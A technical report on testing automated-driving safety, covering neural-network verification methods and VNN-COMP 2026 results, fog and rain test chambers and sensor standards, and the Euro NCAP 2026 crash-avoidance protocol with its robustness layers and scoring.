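ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The readings are 1.0 and 0.5, and each may be off by up to 0.1, so *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The car must brake firmly, which here means *y* < −0.7.

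Interval arithmetic carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither. The output therefore lies between 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4 and 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. Since −0.6 is above the limit of −0.7, this calculation does not prove that the output stays within the limit.

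The requirement still holds. Because both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = −2*x*₂, which lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The interval bound is too loose because it combines a difference of 0.7, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 1.1, with a sum of 1.3, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 0.9.

One remedy is to cut the region into pieces and calculate the bound for each piece separately.

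| Pieces | Highest possible *y*, by intervals | Proves *y* < −0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −0.60 | No |
| *x*₂ cut in half | −0.60 | No |
| *x*₁ cut in half | −0.70 | No, just short |
| *x*₁ cut into three | −0.73 | Yes |

Cutting *x*₂ does not reduce the error, which comes from *x*₁, so a good tool has to choose its cuts well. Even with well-chosen cuts, this method works only when there are few inputs. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁸¹¹² pieces.

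Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. In this case the formula simplifies to −2*x*₂, and one pass is enough. It is harder when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. If *x*₂ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, the difference would lie between −0.1 and 0.7, and ReLU would bend at zero. The tool can then replace the bent function with a straight line that is never below it, 0.875(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.0875. This gives

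*y* ≤ −0.125*x*₁ − 1.875*x*₂ + 0.0875 ≤ −0.775

which proves the requirement, while plain intervals still give −0.6. The line costs a little precision, since the true maximum is −0.8.

Intervals and straight-line bounds are forms of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that is certain to contain it. This method cannot miss a violation, but it may fail to prove a property that is true. A solver instead looks for an exact answer by treating the bend as two cases. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive, *y* = −2*x*₂, which is at most −0.8. If it is negative, *y* = −(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is at most −1.3. Both cases meet the requirement. But *n* undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so the leading tools calculate straight-line bounds first and split a ReLU into two cases only where the bounds are too loose. Engineers call this branch and bound, and graphics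 processors can work on many of the cases in parallel.

### From one decision to a whole journey

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version that researchers study has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. One property to be proved is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, the proof can cover a wide range of encounters.

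Early tools took from seconds to days to check each property, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the written rule, but not necessarily that two aircraft would collide.

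Correct individual decisions do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because each turn changes the network's next input. A reachability proof covers this loop, but it needs a model of how the aircraft move. The verification tool starts with the set of all permitted initial states, bounds the commands the network could give, then bounds the states that could follow, and repeats this for every step. If none of these sets contains a collision state, the system is safe in the model.

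Loose bounds grow quickly in a loop. Suppose a car is up to 1 m from the centre of its lane and its controller removes half of the deviation at each step. After ten steps, the car is within 1 mm of the centre. Plain interval arithmetic, however, treats the deviation (−1 to 1 m) and the correction (−0.5 to 0.5 m) as independent, even though the correction always points towards the centre. It therefore gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 m after one step, and a bound of almost 58 m after ten.

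Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced this loss by carrying linear formulas from one step to the next and by splitting states during the run. They tried their tool on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for controllers in a loop. The requirement was false in four, and the tool proved it in six of the other eight. For an adaptive cruise control with six state variables, the tool covered 50 steps in 0.5 seconds, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor drone problem, which has 12 state variables, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. Research on such problems continues in an annual competition, most recently described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

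Sometimes a proof about a single step covers any number of steps. In the lane example, each step reduces any deviation of up to 1 m to at most 0.5 m, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre can never leave that band. VNN-COMP has a set of 12 such problems, in which a network describes the safe set for a control task with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

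These proofs depend on the model of the machine. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with separate time steps, as the competition's guidelines advised, so their results do not cover what happens between the steps. Their controllers also receive numbers such as distance and speed, so a proof of this kind for the braking car would have to assume that perception reports the pedestrian's distance within a known error. If the camera network misses the pedestrian, the proof no longer applies.

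### What the tools could handle in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A tool gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%). The table shows some of its results.

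| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
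| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof is possible depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers, but it consists mostly of operations that straight lines describe well, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers multiply signals by one another, which is harder to bound. The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because participants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include. The winning team had proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track.

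The problem closest to the braking car uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2. The detector must still produce at least one sufficiently confident box with the right label after any small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But the images measure 52 × 52 pixels, and a full HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels.

Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another 6.6% remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each, which leaves about 11% where the answer was right but a change this small could make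 it wrong. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% of images correctly and had proofs for only 35.5% at that level. A test report should give all of these shares, because counting undecided images as failures would understate the network's robustness and leaving them out would overstate it. The shares also depend on which images the tester chose.

A laboratory can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it cannot check a proof that way. Tools sometimes give wrong or unsupported answers, for which α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but it had received ten penalties elsewhere. A false proof in this set would be hard to expose because the designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.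 The 123 proofs in the table are therefore a safer estimate of what is possible. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, a laboratory can run two unrelated tools and include problems with known answers.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems and received no penalties.

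A proof may also not hold exactly on the computer in the car. Many tools model the network with exact real numbers, whereas a processor rounds after each operation, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware. The difference is larger if engineers store the weights with fewer digits after the proof. They then need to verify the final version, or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express requirements that involve more than one network.

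### Fog is not a small change to each pixel

The main objection to these proofs is that they often cover the wrong changes. A proof that covers shifts of one or two brightness levels in each pixel accounts for faint sensor noise, but not for fog, which changes many pixels greatly and in a coordinated way, or for a person's odd posture, which changes the shapes in the image. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as current challenges.

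Enlarging the permitted change does not solve the problem. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 0.7. If half of their light reaches the camera through fog with a brightness of 0.8, the wall appears at 0.75 and the coat at 0.45, a change of 0.35 for the coat, or 89 of 255 levels. But if every pixel may change by 0.35 independently, the coat can rise to 0.4 while the wall falls to 0.4, and the pedestrian disappears. No detector could pass, even though the fog itself leaves a clear contrast of 0.3.

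A better approach is to verify the network against a model of the physical change. In a simple fog model, each pixel equals *t* times its clear value plus (1 − *t*) times the brightness of the fog, where *t* is the share of light that gets through. Engineers can put this formula in front of the detector as an extra layer. The region to verify then has a single input, *t*, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the tool can split that range into as many pieces as necessary. Real fog requires more inputs, because *t* falls with distance and varies across the scene.

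Several VNN-COMP problems work this way. In one set, a generative network learned how handwritten digits look when slanted, and a classifier must read every version correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases. Another set concerns an aircraft that taxis by camera. A generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the controller can be checked over only four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 cases.

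Such proofs can still cover only a narrow range of conditions, as the MetaRoom problems show. In these problems, a network has to keep recognising an object while a camera moves or turns slightly in a room that researchers scanned in three dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. Covering 10 cm along one axis would take 5,000 regions of that size. The competition version also turns each movement into a separate range for every pixel, which discards information about how the pixels change together that a physical model is meant to keep.

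Where no formula exists, the proof depends on how realistic the generative network is. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, one network draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools found eight proofs and 12 counterexamples among 21 cases. A counterexample may mean that the second network estimated the distance incorrectly, or that the first drew the vehicle in the wrong place. ISO/IEC therefore treats such requirements as proxies for real conditions. To cover a crouching child or a person carrying a mattress, engineers would have to train the generator on examples, and the proof would not cover any posture the generator had not learned to draw.

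## Reproducing rain, fog, glare and sensor damage

A formula for fog, in a proof or in image-editing software, contains only the effects that someone wrote into it. A weather chamber puts real water between a sensor and a pedestrian, so it can also reveal effects that nobody modelled, such as drops running down a camera's cover. But chambers also introduce errors, because water from a nozzle a few metres up does not fall quite like rain.

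### How weather and damage reach the sensor

Fog droplets scatter light from the pedestrian away from the camera and light from the sky and headlights into it. In uniform daytime fog, contrast falls with distance at the same rate as the intensity of a light beam. With 100 m visibility, a pedestrian 36.1 m away keeps about 34% of the original contrast, and with 50 m visibility about 11%. At night, the car's own headlights light up the droplets just ahead, so brighter beams can make the image worse.

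Fog weakens a lidar pulse and reflects some of it back early, so the sensor may report points in empty air. Raindrops, though far fewer than fog droplets, can also cause false returns. Fog and rain affect radar less because its waves are longer. At 76.75 GHz, a typical frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Large raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain can still weaken the signal and add false echoes.

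Water on the sensor is a separate problem. A drop on a camera's cover bends the light passing through it and blurs part of the image. The amount of water that reaches the cover depends on the car's speed. Drops 2 mm across fall at about 6.5 m/s, and a car travelling at 50 km/h moves through them at 13.9 m/s. Ignoring the air flow around the car, rain of 10 mm/h then delivers about as much water to an upright cover as 21 mm/h would to the ground. The same cover stays almost dry on a parked car in still air, so a stationary test can miss much of the effect.

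Low sun overloads a camera's pixels. Beyond a certain brightness, a pixel gives its maximum value, so a pedestrian in the overloaded part of the image disappears. Stray reflections inside the lens also reduce contrast elsewhere in the image by brightening dark areas. Sunlight contains the infrared wavelengths that lidars use, so it can hide a weak echo.

Dirt on a sensor's cover blocks and scatters light. To make a dirt test repeatable, a laboratory can apply a weighed amount of dust and measure how much light still gets through. Vibration during an exposure blurs the image. If a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view shakes by 0.1 degrees either way, 30 times a second, a 10-millisecond exposure can smear a point over about five pixels.

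A small misalignment can matter more than either. Suppose a camera 1.3 m above a flat road estimates distance by locating the point where the pedestrian's feet touch the ground. At 26.2 m, that point lies 2.8 degrees below the horizon. If a knock tilts the camera by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate becomes 31.8 m or 22.3 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. The first error overstates the distance by 5.6 m, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 0.4 s. A laboratory can test this by tilting the mount in known steps, and can check the alignment again after shaking the sensor on a vibration table.

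### Metres, millimetres and lux

Visibility is the distance over which a parallel beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength, as Liandrat, Duthon and colleagues explain in *A review of Cerema PAVIN fog & rain platform*. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, and under a French road standard, visibility below 400 m is critical for safety. Laboratories measure visibility with a transmissometer, which sends light across a known distance. If 30% of the light crosses 10 m, visibility is about 25 m.

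A rain rate of 1 mm/h means one litre of water per square metre per hour. The same French standard classes an hourly average above 7.5 mm/h as heavy rain. The effect on a sensor also depends on drop size. Eight drops of 1 mm contain as much water as one drop of 2 mm, but together they block twice as much light. They also fall at about 4 m/s instead of 6.5 m/s, so they stay in the air longer. At the same rain rate, the smaller drops therefore block about three times as much light at any moment. Laboratories measure drop size and speed with a disdrometer, an instrument that records how falling drops interrupt a laser beam.

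Illuminance, in lux, is the amount of visible light that reaches a surface, and full sunlight gives roughly 100,000 lux. Two lamps that produce the same illuminance can affect a camera differently if one appears larger than the other. The sun appears about half a degree across. A lamp that appears 5 degrees across and produces the same illuminance has a surface about 90 times dimmer, so it may not saturate the pixels as the sun would. Lux is also a poor measure for lidar, because it follows the sensitivity of the human eye and leaves out infrared.

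### Inside a fog and rain chamber

The French public agency Cerema has run a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand since the 1980s. Its PAVIN platform was 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2.2 m high, large enough for a car, dummies and road signs. Fog thins as its droplets evaporate or settle. Since 2003, the system has compensated by injecting small amounts of new fog, which holds visibility at a chosen level between 10 and 200 m with an uncertainty of 10%. To test lighter fog, with visibility up to 1,000 m, operators record while the fog clears.

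The platform makes fog with small droplets, like fog over land, and fog with larger droplets, like sea fog. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean droplet diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres. *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions*, a study of more than 12,000 droplet measurements from the platform, confirmed that the two types differ and that both lie within the range found in natural fog. That range is wide, though, and Cerema expected a new building to bring its sea fog closer to natural sea fog.

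Cerema added rain in the late 2000s. *WP3 State of the Art and Inventory of the Existing Situation*, by Régnier, Kalouguine and colleagues, gives a range from 20 mm/h for up to 100 minutes to 180 mm/h for up to nine minutes. Run for their maximum times, both use about 30 litres of water per square metre, which suggests that the water supply limits how long the rain can run. The instruments, listed in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), take a reading every second and measure visibility from 5 to 1,000 m and rain up to 1,200 mm/h.

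The main weakness was the low ceiling, which left raindrops too little height to reach their terminal speed. A 2 mm drop that starts from rest at 2.2 m reaches only about 65% of that speed by the time it is 1 m above the floor. At the correct rain rate, the air at that height then contains about 50% too many drops of this size. In the new building, where the nozzles were planned at 5.5 m, the same drop would reach about 94%. Cerema designed the building to be 50 m long, 7 m wide and 6 m high. The design included recycled water for longer runs and an access road in line with the hall so cars can drive in at realistic speeds. Cerema scheduled the inauguration for 3 October 2024.

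Régnier and colleagues counted only seven such facilities in the world that can produce rain or fog on demand for road scenarios and accept outside customers. Few of them suit the braking car, whose ODD ends at 10 mm/h. In that survey, PAVIN's rain starts at 20 mm/h, and the lowest setting at CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, is 16 mm/h. If the car passes there, it has handled heavier rain than its ODD requires, but if it fails, the team still does not know how it performs at 10 mm/h. Among the seven, only a hall in Japan run by the car-parts maker Denso and an outdoor road in Virginia offer lighter rain.

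### One test, from the dry run to the report

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a test at CARISSMA with a lidar, a radar and a pedestrian dummy. The researchers recorded data without rain or fog as a baseline, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and in fog with 20 m and 6 m visibility. Visibility in the fog drifted between 17 and 23 m at the 20 m setting and between 5 and 7 m at the 6 m setting.

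These drifts in visibility have a large effect on lidar. If the dummy stands 15 m away and the fog weakens the laser as much as visible light, four times as much of a lidar pulse remains after the round trip at 23 m visibility as at 17 m, and about 170 times as much remains at 7 m as at 5 m. Averaging all frames at one setting would combine results from very different conditions, so a laboratory should log visibility with every frame and compare frames with similar readings.

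To repeat this test for the braking car, a team would first clean the sensor, check its alignment and record a target of known reflectance. It would then record the dummy in clear air at each distance in the plan. Next, it would fill the hall with fog, wait until visibility settles, record the dummy again, and move to the next setting. It would then clear the hall and repeat the clear-air recordings without wiping the sensor cover. If the lidar returned 200 points per frame from the dummy before the fog and only 170 afterwards, something other than fog in the air caused the loss, perhaps condensation on the cover or a change in the sensor's temperature. Without this second baseline, the team would attribute all the points lost during the fog test to fog in the air.

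As on a test track, the order of the settings can distort the results. For *LIBRE* (2020), a collection of lidar recordings from a 200 m hall at the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), researchers started at 10 m visibility. They drove towards the targets and back, waited 30 seconds for the fog to thin, and repeated this until visibility seemed to exceed 80 m. This gives many fog densities in one session, but the densest fog always comes first, when the sensor's cover has had the least time to get wet.

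The test report should give the measured visibility or rain rate with its uncertainty, the drop sizes, the lighting, the distances, the dummy's clothing, the condition of the sensor's cover and the sensor's software version. It should also list any runs the team discarded and why. A statement that the lidar "works in 20 m fog" would omit most of what another laboratory needs to repeat the result.

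### How far artificial rain differs from real rain

The researchers at CARISSMA considered reproducibility more important than how closely artificial weather resembles natural weather. This is reasonable for comparing two sensors in the same hall, but not enough for deciding whether a car may drive in rain of 10 mm/h, because the artificial rain must then represent natural rain.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from the European ROADVIEW project at two facilities.

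| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured mean (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A system that passed at a nominal 50 mm/h had therefore been tested at 31 mm/h at one site and 39 mm/h at the other. Most of the errors make the test easier than its label indicates.

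Xia and colleagues then measured the artificial rain in one facility at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared the drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. At the facility's "drizzle" setting, the average rain rate ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h between parallel paths along the lane. Many places had too many small, slow drops, and the places with the right amount of water were often not those where the drops most resembled natural rain.

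They also placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar and compared the returns with recordings made in real rain with the same type of lidar and dummy. On the two wettest paths, the number of points and their brightness were at or below the low end of the range for real rain. On the driest path, the lidar returned more points than in real rain of the same intensity. Moving the dummy a couple of metres sideways could therefore make the test too hard or too easy.

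Xia and colleagues recommend two of the six paths they assessed, one of which they describe as equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h of real rain. The ±0.31 mm/h is the uncertainty of a weighted average, enlarged by correction factors they chose. The rain along that path varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. They studied one facility at one setting. They also took the rain rate from a disdrometer, although *Rain Validation*, which describes ROADVIEW's methods, reports that the project's own disdrometer is unsuitable for measuring the intensity of artificial rain. ROADVIEW's team instead collected water in a container for 30 minutes and weighed it. Using both methods is sensible, since the container gives the amount of water and the disdrometer gives the sizes and speeds of the drops.

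*A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) reports tests of several lidars at PAVIN in which some heavier rain settings degraded the data less than lighter ones. According to Xia and colleagues, the number of points on the target partly recovered at 120 mm/h, probably because the operators had changed the nozzles, which altered the drop sizes and spray pattern. The lidars in the *LIBRE* tests also detected "rain pillars", columns of water beneath the sprinklers that do not exist in natural rain. A perception network could mistake these columns for posts, or learn to recognise the chamber from them.

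Artificial fog can be unrealistic too. Régnier and colleagues report that most droplets in CARISSMA's indoor fog are smaller than 1 micrometre, compared with 3 to 6 micrometres in natural fog. Droplets that small scatter infrared less than visible light, so a lidar might perform better there than in natural fog with the same visibility. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), which reports sensor tests in the same hall, calls the fog realistic. Three of the researchers who reported the small droplets work at Cerema, which runs a competing facility, but an outside laboratory could check the sizes with a droplet counter.

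Indoor facilities are also limited in distance and light. Most have about 50 m of rain or fog. A laboratory can imitate a longer path with denser fog, because 25 m at 50 m visibility blocks as much light as 50 m at 100 m visibility. But the nearer target looks larger to a camera and returns a stronger echo to a lidar, so denser fog only partly replaces the missing distance. Low sun through fog or rain is also hard to reproduce. PAVIN was the only indoor facility in the survey with real sunlight, and even there the sun is low in the right direction only at certain times. JARI's hall has a strong lamp, but when the *LIBRE* vehicle came near the brightest area, the lidar recorded almost nothing from the targets, the road or the wall ahead. Track programmes such as Euro NCAP's include some glare and darkness but no controlled fog.

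### Standards for the sensors themselves

No published standard specifies how much rain or fog a car's sensors must withstand. The existing documents mostly help laboratories determine what a sensor can do in good conditions and check the measuring instruments.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/DIS 13228 | Draft, vote closed by June 2026 | Lidar range, precision, false points, interference | False returns from rain and dust, pass marks |
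| IEEE 2020-2024 | Active standard, published March 2025 | Image quality of car cameras | Whether a network detects a pedestrian |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Technical specification, published 2019 | Sensors that protect people from machinery | Detailed tests for each type of sensor |
| EN 18097 | Standard, 2026 | Calibration of rain gauges that do not collect water | Accuracy outside the laboratory |

ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026) specifies a narrow test of a lidar's range. The laboratory sets up a flat target that reflects 10% of the light, in air with more than 20 km visibility and preferably at 75,000 to 100,000 lux. It moves the target away in steps and measures the share of expected points that come back correctly. The range is the distance at which this share falls to a chosen level, but the draft leaves the level blank. Laboratories would have to document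 the level they choose, but one could use 50% and another 90%, and they would report different ranges for the same sensor.

To test the effect of glare, a technician places a light half a metre from the lidar, records at least 100 frames with the light off and on, and counts the points that have shifted by more than a set distance, for which ISO recommends 0.6 m. If the light is an artificial lamp, the technician must measure its infrared output in watts per square metre, which avoids the problem with lux. The targets must have a traceable calibration, and their reflectance must be within 2 percentage points of the stated value. ISO's procedure for false points excludes false returns from rain, spray and dust. Voting by ISO members on the draft had closed by 2 June 2026. According to Xia and colleagues, an ISO working group is building on the draft to develop tests in rain and other bad weather.

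IEEE (2025) published its standard for car cameras on 21 March 2025. According to IEEE's *P2020* working group, it contains measurements and viewing tests by people so that carmakers and suppliers can describe image quality in the same terms. A laboratory could use these methods to measure how much quality a camera loses when its cover is wet or dusty, but it would still have to run the perception network to find out whether the loss matters.

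IEC TS 62998-1 applies to sensors that protect people, such as a scanner that stops a mobile robot, when no standard exists for that type of sensor. Manufacturers have to consider how reliably the sensor detects a person in conditions such as light, rain or dust, and state the limits of its use. A laboratory should check the IEC catalogue for a newer edition before citing the specification.

The instruments also need checking. SIST's *Hydrometry* (2026), the Slovenian edition of EN 18097, covers laboratory calibration of rain gauges that sense drops without collecting them, such as disdrometers. A calibrated gauge can still give unrepresentative readings of the rain in a chamber if the technician places it under a nozzle.

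### From the sensor to the brakes

Replaying the chamber recordings through the car's perception and tracking software is the cheapest way to find out how losing lidar points affects safety. This requires synchronised data from all the sensors the car combines, recorded in the same fog. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, for example, researchers fixed a lidar, a radar and a camera to one stationary mount and recorded a white car.

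Suppose the replay shows that the car first detects the dummy reliably at 22 m instead of the 26.2 m it needs to stop on a wet road from 50 km/h. It travels 6.9 m before the brakes take hold, which leaves 15.1 m to slow down. Braking at 5 m/s², it hits the dummy at √(13.9² − 2 × 5 × 15.1) ≈ 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. The team can compare this speed with a limit on impact speed, which it could not do with a number of lost points.

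The calculation assumes that the software behaves the same way in a moving car as it does with recordings of a stationary dummy. A replay is also an open-loop test, so the car cannot slow down as visibility gets worse. Driving the car through the chamber closes the loop, but space is limited. At 60 km/h on a wet road, the car must detect the dummy from at least 36.1 m away. In a 50 m hall, that leaves only 13.9 m, or 0.8 s, for detection after the car enters the rain. If it fails, the cause may be the sudden change at the entrance rather than the rain itself. A longer rain area, such as JARI's 100 m, reduces this problem.

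A third option, called vehicle-in-the-loop testing, is to drive the real car on an empty track and add virtual road users. Régnier and colleagues describe an experiment in Hungary in which an automated car behaved the same way with a virtual pedestrian as with a real one. The software inserted the pedestrian after perception, directly into the data used for decisions. Such a test therefore omits fog's effect on the sensors unless the team adds it back, for example by delaying the virtual pedestrian's appearance by the time measured in the chamber.

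The tyres need a separate check. Many test tracks can wet the road but leave the air clear, so the sensors work as they would on a dry day. The outdoor facilities in Virginia and South Korea can produce rain over 800 m and 400 m of road respectively, long enough to test detection and braking together at speed. Wind can change the rain between runs at these sites, so the team has to measure it during every run.

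## Track tests with deliberate variation

Most test tracks have clear air and dry asphalt, so testers vary the traffic situation instead of the weather. A laboratory can make a pedestrian dummy walk faster, start closer to the road or pass behind a lamp post, then check whether the car still brakes in time. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, added tests of this kind to its crash-avoidance rating in January 2026. Euro NCAP (2025) called the new rules its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009.

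Cars take the same tests and are rated on how they behave, whatever sensors or software they use. Laboratories record whether the car warns the driver, brakes or steers in time, and its speed at impact if it hits the target. The result does not show whether a failure began in perception or in control, which an engineer needs to know to repair it. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, consider this distinction of little value to consumers and expect it to become harder to draw as AI spreads from perception to control.

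### Why fixed test points were not enough

Euro NCAP has tested automatic emergency braking since 2014. Its laboratories found that some systems behaved inconsistently when conditions deviated slightly from the test, and Palao and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can optimise a system for a narrow set of test conditions without making it equally good outside them. The old test with a braking car ahead used one combination of speeds, one impact location, two following distances and two rates of deceleration, which made four cases, all published in advance. Engineers could repeat these cases on their own track and adjust the software until the car passed, without learning how it behaved 10 km/h faster or half a metre to the side.

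This can happen without anyone cheating. A similar problem in machine learning is overfitting, in which a network does well on the examples it was trained on and worse on new ones. If developers include track recordings in the training data, a network may learn to recognise the standard dummy better than it recognises people.

The 2026 version of the same test pairs each of eleven speed combinations with seven impact locations, which makes 77 cases. The impact location is the point across the car's width where the target would touch it if the car did not react, from 0% at the edge nearest the kerb to 100% at the opposite edge. Euro NCAP also adds robustness layers, its term for single controlled variations such as a lead car that brakes harder than usual.

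### From the prediction to the score

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer predicts a result for every combination of speed and impact location before the laboratory tests the car. In most braking tests, the result is a colour based on the impact speed. These are the impact speed limits for each colour in a test at 60 km/h.

| Colour | Impact speed | Share of the points |
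|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 km/h | 100% |
| Yellow | up to 10 km/h | 75% |
| Orange | above 10, up to 20 km/h | 50% |
| Brown | above 20, up to 30 km/h | 25% |
| Red | above 30 km/h | 0% |

The Standard Range contains the basic cases, and the Extended Range contains harder ones, such as those with higher speeds or only a small overlap between car and target. In the Extended Range, a case earns its full share with any colour except red.

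Frontal collision tests are worth 60 points, with 48 for the Standard Range, 6 for the Extended Range and 6 for robustness layers. Lane departure tests divide their points in roughly the same proportions (80%, 10% and 10%). A car earns points for robustness layers in a scenario only if it scores at least half of the Standard Range points available there, so a car that hits the dummy in every run can't earn points for consistency.

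A manufacturer may base its predictions on simulation or state them without evidence. The laboratory then checks a random sample, usually three cases from the Standard Range and two from the Extended Range. The protocol's numbers add up to 129 track tests for frontal collisions, not counting repeats. Head-on scenarios and some of the fastest ones are too risky for the equipment, so the manufacturer submits its own track data or simulations for a random selection of those cases.

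Random checks with a penalty for misses lower the score a manufacturer can expect from exaggerating. Suppose a manufacturer predicts green for a whole Standard Range although a quarter of the cases are really yellow. An honest prediction would earn 94% of the points. With three random tests, the laboratory has a 42% chance of picking only cases that are really green, in which case the car gets 100%. One miss cuts the score to 67%, and two cut it to zero. On average, the false prediction earns about 70%. The penalty is milder for predictions from a simulation that meets Euro NCAP's requirements, where two misses in three tests still leave 33%.

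Robustness layers come in two kinds. Decision and control layers change how the target moves or who is driving, and the laboratory tests them on the track. Perception layers change what the target or its surroundings look like, and the manufacturer mostly supplies its own evidence for these. For each scenario, the laboratory randomly picks one of the decision and control layers the manufacturer has claimed and applies it to all the Standard Range tests in that scenario.

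If the car does worse than predicted with the layer, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test and runs the remaining ones without it. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, fails in all scenarios with that kind. For several layers, however, including a faster pedestrian, the detailed conditions accept a worse result than predicted as long as its colour is not red. A car that the manufacturer expects to stop from 60 km/h could therefore hit the faster dummy at 30 km/h and still pass that layer.

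There is no penalty here like the one that discourages exaggerated predictions. When a layer fails, the manufacturer loses only the points for that layer, so it is no worse off for making a doubtful claim. The claim may also go unchecked. Four pedestrian scenarios include a layer for the pedestrian's speed, and each has three or four layers in the draw. If a manufacturer claims them all and the laboratory draws one layer per scenario, there is a 28% chance that the laboratory never draws the speed layer.

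### A pedestrian from the near side

In CPNA, one of the basic scenarios, an adult pedestrian crosses from the kerb side with nothing in the way. The dummy starts 4.0 m from the car's centreline and reaches its walking speed of 5 km/h within the first metre. In the 25% version, it would meet the car a quarter of the way across the car's front. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026, Technical Bulletin CA 002) gives the exact distances for the variations.

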